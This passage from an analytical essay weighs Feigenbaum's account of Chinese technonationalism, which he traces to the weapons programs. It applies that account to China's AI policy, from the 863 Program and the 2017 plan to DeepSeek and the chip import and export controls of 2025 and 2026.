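Gewirtz proposes two origins, nostalgia for imperial glory and awe at Soviet modernization. In 1957 Khrushchev said that the Soviet Union would "catch up and surpass" the United States, and Mao adopted the goal for China. It guided the Great Leap Forward, a campaign that reached far beyond weapons. Gewirtz cites Feigenbaum on how military backwardness contributed to later drives for technology, so he treats the weapons programs as one source among several.

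Feigenbaum's own writing does not rule out an earlier beginning for technonationalist ideas. In the 2017 essay he says that such ideas have characterized the Communist state "since at least the Korean War". He also quotes former premier Wen Jiabao, who appealed to a grievance older than the People's Republic when he argued that China, having come late to the industrial and information revolutions, should not miss the one in energy.

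In the notes to *Soldiers, Weapons and Chinese Development Strategy*, Feigenbaum calls Mao "a reflexive nationalist" on questions of China's destiny as a great power. He quotes an October 1954 speech in which Mao complained that China was weak in industry, agriculture and culture as well as military strength.

The best defense of the book is that many countries have suffered humiliation without building a national system for choosing and funding advanced technology. Feigenbaum can grant that resentment over past defeats was old and still argue that Nie and his colleagues turned it into budgets, priorities and organizations. To check this, historians would have to see whether the NDSTC took its staff or methods from the arsenals or the Nationalist commission. If it did, the weaponeers were continuing an older tradition; otherwise, Feigenbaum is right about where the institutions began, even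 though the ideas were much older.

### The recommendation at the end

Feigenbaum's closing advice that China move away from state programs fits awkwardly with his long account of how those programs advanced Chinese technology.

The two parts do not strictly contradict each other. A method can work well while a country copies existing technology and badly once it has to guess what to invent. But the main part of the book gives readers reason to doubt that China would take Feigenbaum's advice. The military approach to technology had outlasted Mao, Deng's cuts and twenty years of market reform, so it was unlikely to disappear because an outside scholar thought it inefficient. Readers who mistook the recommendation for a forecast would have expected the state programs to fade.

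Naughton and Segal, writing two years before the book came out, avoided this problem by distinguishing China's goal from the policies it used to pursue it. They thought China was giving up many traditional technonationalist policies, such as central planning, but still aimed for technological independence. In their account, officials adopted each new policy because the last one had disappointed them, and would try something else if the current policies failed. They added that a national champion no longer had to be state-owned, as long as it was Chinese.

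They also describe the Torch Plan of 1988, which is hard to credit to either the state or entrepreneurs alone. It promoted the commercial use of new technology and set up high-technology zones inspired by Silicon Valley. The agency in charge acted more as a fund-raiser and broker than as an investor. Investment under the plan grew from 100 million yuan at the start to 4.4 billion by 1992. Gewirtz describes a similar mix of state and private effort at the computer maker Lenovo and the telecommunications firm Huawei. Lenovo began as a side business of an engineer at the state-run Chinese Academy of Sciences, and Huawei received tens of billions in loans from state banks.

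Feigenbaum had become more cautious by 2017. He wrote that China was already a world leader in ultra-high-voltage power lines and civil nuclear reactors, and that it had turned three of its power-line standards into international ones. He still expected planned innovation to run into trouble. He had earlier presented entrepreneurship as something China had yet to embrace, but he now wrote that a generation of Chinese had learned from Silicon Valley's start-ups, and that state-led programs were "a pretty consistent theme" alongside them.

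His two examples of success, power lines and reactors, resemble the bomb in that the state is the buyer. State-owned companies purchase them, so the engineers know who the customer is and what it needs. This suggests that Chinese state programs do best where the state is also the buyer, which is a narrower claim than the one at the end of the book. Testing it would require comparing many industries, including failed programs, which rarely get official histories.

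## What the book explains about China's AI policy

### Feigenbaum's extension of the argument

In August 2017, about three weeks after China published a national AI plan, Feigenbaum applied his argument to artificial intelligence in an essay looking back on the book. Western newspapers were describing a fight between China and the United States for dominance in semiconductors and biotechnology, and China's wish for AI to be "made in China by 2030". Feigenbaum argued that none of this should surprise people, because Beijing had measured itself against foreign technology leaders since the 1950s. He thought it was a mistake to credit the new programs solely to Xi Jinping, China's leader since 2012.

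He did identify two changes. China increasingly required foreign firms that wanted contracts there to transfer technology, and it had become rich. State-owned ChemChina bought Syngenta, a Swiss company with technology for genetically modified crops, and a Chinese investor bid in 2016 for Aixtron, a German firm in the chip industry. Unlike the officials who argued over Nie's programs in 1961, later leaders could pay for AI, chips and biotechnology at once, so it is harder to tell from recent budgets what they value most.

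Feigenbaum's argument helps explain why the Chinese state would want good AI models made in China. Neither the book nor the essay explains how Chinese companies learned to build them. The book's history stops in the early 2000s, and the essay mentions AI only in its opening lines.

In November 2019 Feigenbaum said technonationalism was returning in many countries, including the United States. Governments believed that AI and a few other technologies would be the foundation of both work and defense, and each wanted its own country to make them. By 2030, China hoped to prevail in AI and South Korea hoped to make its hydrogen standards the global ones. He added that the United States was copying parts of the state-led approach.

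This wider version of the argument is a problem for the book, because if South Korea, which never built nuclear weapons, can become technonationalist, a country does not need a bomb program to acquire that outlook. The weaponeers' influence may still explain the form technonationalism took in China, such as the habit of naming priority fields and putting scientists in charge of them.

### Whether his view changed

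The book advised China to give up state direction, partly because Feigenbaum thought the country's old enemies no longer threatened it. He has since dropped that premise. In *How China Wants High-Tech To Power Its Economy To The Top*, Feigenbaum (2024) wrote that China's geopolitical environment had "deteriorated precipitously" over the previous five to seven years. Washington was restricting technology flows to China and pressing its allies to do the same. He said this partly explained Xi's emphasis on technology.

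His view of the economics has also changed, though less. The 2024 article describes a four-part Chinese strategy: investing in frontier technology, applying technology to older industries, exporting Chinese engineering standards, and trading access to the Chinese market for foreign know-how. He thought the combination could bring Chinese firms "tangible new advantages" and warned readers not to dismiss Xi's slogan for it, "new productive forces", as empty. In 2003 he had put more weight on how state direction obstructed markets.

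The shift was gradual. Feigenbaum's earlier blog post, *China Assaults the High-Tech Frontier*, had already named high-speed rail as a field in which China led. *A Chinese Puzzle* (Feigenbaum, 2018) argued that "reform" in Xi's China can mean things other than market liberalization. If so, there is less reason to expect Chinese officials to want what the book recommended.

In a mid-2025 interview with the podcast Pacific Polarity, *America's Misperception of Asian Challenges and Aspirations*, Feigenbaum called China's semiconductor effort "not so successful" and its electric-vehicle supply chain much more successful. He was most enthusiastic about Shenzhen, a southern city where hardware companies can design, build and revise a product quickly and within a small area. He made similar remarks about small electronics firms in 1999, so his admiration for entrepreneurs has not changed.

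In these later articles, Feigenbaum neither repeats nor withdraws his 2003 advice. Some of the difference comes from the audience, because in the book he advised China, while in the articles he tells foreign companies and American officials what to expect. But he has also changed his mind about China's security and now gives the state's strategy more credit.

### From the 863 Program to the 2017 plan

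The 863 Program funded work on intelligent computing and robotics decades before the 2017 plan. Its computing planners first looked to Japan's Fifth Generation project, a government effort begun in 1982 to build machines that could reason. They then turned to more practical parallel computers, which split a task among many processors. In 1990 the program set up a national research center for intelligent computing systems under the computer scientist Li Guojie. The center produced the first Dawning computer in 1993, and the Dawning line led to a supercomputer company now called Sugon. The US Commerce Department restricted exports to Sugon in 2019, citing military uses of its machines.

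The engineer Jiang Xinsong led the program's automation work and directed an institute in Shenyang that built industrial and underwater robots. Siasun, a large Chinese robot maker, is named after him.

These projects gave China supercomputers, robots and trained people, but had little direct connection with the large language models Chinese companies now build, which are trained on huge amounts of text. The projects are good evidence that the state funded AI-related research long before Xi Jinping took power, but weaker evidence that this research produced today's models.

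China's cabinet published the New Generation AI Development Plan in July 2017. Under the plan, China was to keep pace with the world's leading countries by 2020, lead in some areas by 2025 and become the world's main center of AI innovation by 2030. All three goals describe China's position relative to other countries, which is benchmarking in Feigenbaum's sense.

One prominent scientist has proposed reviving the bomb program's model. In March 2023 Zhu Songchun, who had left a professorship in Los Angeles to head an AI institute in Beijing, urged China to treat artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a modern "Two Bombs, One Satellite". AGI is a hypothetical system that would match people across most intellectual tasks. Zhu made the proposal as a member of China's top political advisory body, whose members submit thousands of proposals a year. Like the scientists who wrote the 1986 letter,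 he was asking the state to back his own field. The leadership has not adopted his idea as its AI policy.

Several recent studies describe a state approach similar to Nie's. Cheung (2025), in *China's Competitive Model for Strategic Science, Technology, and Innovation Development*, lists authoritarian control and the capacity to mobilize resources among the strengths that Chinese authorities are using. RAND, an American research organization, finds that industrial policy under Xi has become more centralized and more closely linked to security. It also calls the system "finance-driven" and counts 18 policy instruments, some of them overseas, whereas Nie worked mainly with budgets, orders and access to the premier.

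But China's AI policy could continue older Chinese practices without continuing those of the weapons programs. Bequelin's *Shooting the Suns* (2026) places the policy in a longer Chinese history of using science for development and state-building. That history fits both Feigenbaum's account and the accounts that start before the bomb.

Feigenbaum wrote in the 2019 article that technonationalists want technology "diffused—but held closely". The export controls that China proposed in October 2026 fit this description well, because they would let AI products spread while keeping some of the know-how in China. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), the draft covers 23 AI technologies, including some for models, agents and computing clusters. Foreigners could still use Chinese models through websites and apps, and the draft exempts technology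 already public through open-source releases.

### Private firms, wide use and spin-on

China's best-known AI models came from competing companies, and no equivalent of the NDSTC directed their work. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that rivaled leading American ones, and shares in Nvidia, the dominant American maker of AI chips, fell sharply. Fortune (2025) described DeepSeek as one of many competitors, alongside the technology giants Alibaba and ByteDance and smaller startups. Paul Triolo, a technology policy consultant, told the magazine that DeepSeek could revive China's economy "in ways the government could never figure out how to do".

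The state had some influence on DeepSeek. The Washington think tank CNAS (2025) traces the company to High-Flyer, a hedge fund that used AI to trade stocks. A government crackdown on speculative investment in 2021 pushed High-Flyer toward AI research, and DeepSeek later received "national high-tech enterprise" status, which brings tax breaks and subsidies. The status is weak evidence of state direction, since several hundred thousand Chinese companies hold it. The crackdown mattered more, but it worked by making speculative investment less attractive. This is very different from Nie's method of choosing a weapon and assembling the people to build it.

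Local governments also complicate the comparison with the bomb program. *Winning the Defining Contest* (Williams 2025) describes a strategy driven both by orders from above and by cities and companies below. Local governments provided two-thirds of China's science and technology funding in 2022. The inland city of Hefei manages twelve government-backed venture funds, and even Moutai, a state-owned liquor maker, created funds to invest in chips and biotechnology. Williams cites Feigenbaum's 2024 article for the top-down part of this strategy and does not present the cities' role as a legacy of the weapons programs. Cities compete with one another for companies, unlike Nie's project teams, which competed over designs for one customer.

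Brookings' *Are the US and China really in an AI "race"?* (2026) has a different emphasis, arguing that private investment drives American AI while state planning drives Chinese AI. This comparison is reasonable because the Chinese state does more to set priorities, but it is less informative about who builds the models, which in both countries is mostly companies.

Chinese officials also want something different from AI than Mao wanted from the bomb. Chan (2026), a China specialist at Brookings, told a US House committee in April 2026 that Chinese policymakers want to use AI as a general-purpose technology across many industries and services, and are not trying to achieve AGI. A recent national program, which Chan calls "AI Plus," promotes this broad use. Chatham House's *China’s leaders’ meeting confirms Xi’s authority* (2025) finds the same preference in China's plans for the next five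 years, in which leaders want to apply innovation widely in advanced manufacturing.

In the 2024 article, Feigenbaum also suggested that Beijing might be putting even more emphasis on older industries than on the frontier. His main example was shipbuilding, where designers can use AI to plan components and model how a vessel would behave at sea. Nie put the frontier first, but the present policy pursues both, and its success depends on thousands of factories finding AI useful.

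The relationship between military and civilian technology has also reversed since Nie promised spin-offs. By Feigenbaum's account in 2019, spin-on, the military use of civilian technology, began to replace spin-off in the 1960s, when commercial chips became a source of weapons innovation. AI follows the newer pattern. In the 2025 interview with Pacific Polarity, Feigenbaum pointed out that the AI and fast computers that help medical researchers can also simulate a nuclear test.

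This reversal weakens Nie's economic case but not technonationalism. If companies develop the technologies that armies need, a government has a security reason to care about almost every advanced industry. In 2019, Feigenbaum feared that this thinking would bring back old patterns in many countries.

### Chips and models

The state has a much larger role in chips than in models. A MacroPolo analysis describes Chinese self-reliance as focused fairly narrowly on semiconductors and the machines that make them. China had put hundreds of billions of dollars into its chip industry, mainly as protection against sanctions and supply disruptions. MacroPolo expected homegrown machines to do little for the economy in the medium term and thought even major advances would be catch-up work. Chinese leaders made a similar trade-off in the 1960s, spending heavily to develop technology that foreigners would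 not sell them.

The hardest machine to replace uses extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light to print the smallest circuits on a chip. Reports of a Chinese prototype had appeared by December 2025. *China's EUV Manhattan Project and Export Control Mythbusting with Chris McGuire*, a podcast episode from the Washington think tank CSIS, compares the effort in its title to the American atomic bomb project. The comparison suits the goal, since everyone knows that such a machine can exist and the state will pay for it. It fits less well afterward, because a bomb has to work only once, while a chip factory needs its machines to run reliably for years at a cost customers will accept.

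Beijing has also used its control over imports. According to the South China Morning Post, a Chinese security investigation into Nvidia's H20 chip led to a de facto import ban. Beijing then blocked the more powerful H200 after Washington permitted its export. In April 2026, DeepSeek announced it was switching to Huawei chips. Six days earlier, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had warned that such a move would be "a horrible outcome" for the United States.

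Chinese AI developers had reason to want the American chips. DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, said in a 2024 interview quoted by Williams that the company's problem was the ban on shipments of advanced chips, and never money. DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* notes that access to Nvidia's chips would ease the shortage of computing power at Chinese firms. The leadership held up the H200 deal anyway, putting self-reliance ahead of what the developers of China's best models needed at the time.

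The import restrictions address a problem that the bomb program never had, which is that customers may prefer foreign products. China's reactors and power lines succeeded with state companies as their customers, but many private AI developers would choose an American chip over a Chinese one. By keeping Nvidia out, Beijing gives domestic chipmakers customers, revenue and a chance to improve, but developers have less computing power in the meantime.

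The state mostly leads the development of chips and companies mostly lead the development of models, but there are exceptions on both sides. Huawei, the most important Chinese AI chip designer, is a private company, although state banks have lent to it heavily. The state also influences models by deciding which chips developers can import and, under the draft controls, which technologies they can export. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* attributes the direction of Chinese AI development to both industry constraints and Beijing's policy focus.

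The state intervenes most heavily where foreigners can cut off China's supplies. Companies can train a model in China with published research and whatever chips they have, but they cannot build an advanced chip without machines that very few suppliers make. This pattern is consistent with Feigenbaum's narrower claim that the weaponeers offered a method for a few critical sectors.

The results so far also lend some support to the view that methods for building a bomb do not transfer easily to commercial industries. Feigenbaum thought chips were among China's less successful efforts, while CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition* puts the American lead in frontier models at months, not years. But the comparison is unfair to the state, because chips are harder to copy than models and American restrictions fall directly on chipmaking. CSIS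 also reports American accusations that Chinese developers have used "distillation", which means training a model on a rival model's outputs. If those accusations are right, the private firms had a shortcut that chipmakers lacked.

### Threat and ideology after 2022

In 2003, Feigenbaum could treat ideology and institutions as causes because China's environment was benign, but it no longer is. In October 2022 the United States began restricting sales of advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Any government in that position would have had a reason to build its own chips, whatever its history, so China's chip policy since then is consistent with Feigenbaum's argument but is little evidence for it.

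Policies from before 2022 are more useful evidence. China adopted the 2017 AI plan while its companies could still buy most American AI chips, so the plan looks more like a product of ambition and habit. But the threat to China's chip supply predates 2022, since Washington blocked sales of Intel processors to several Chinese supercomputing centers in 2015. Phenomenal World (2026) dates Beijing's alarm to the first Trump administration's sanctions on ZTE, a Chinese telecommunications company, but also reports that Xi began warning about reliance on other countries soon after coming to power, several years earlier. China's growing imports of food and fuel gave Xi a reason for concern that had little to do with the bomb makers.

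Beijing's refusal of the H200 is the closest recent parallel to Mao's reaction to the 1961 report on Japan. If China wanted its own chips only because it could not buy foreign ones, it should have welcomed the offer. Turning it down suggests that Chinese leaders value domestic production for its own sake. They could also have been planning for the next cutoff, and American policy gives them good reason to. In December 2026 Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* described US controls as at a crossroads between deal-making with China and strict enforcement, and a cautious buyer would hesitate to depend on American chips under those conditions.

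The two causes also reinforce each other. In the 2025 interview with Pacific Polarity, Feigenbaum described an American impulse to control technology and a Chinese impulse to make it at home, and said there is little left that China wants and the United States will sell. Huang and other opponents argue that the controls speed up China's drive for self-sufficiency. If they are right, American policy has strengthened the outlook that Feigenbaum once hoped China would abandon.
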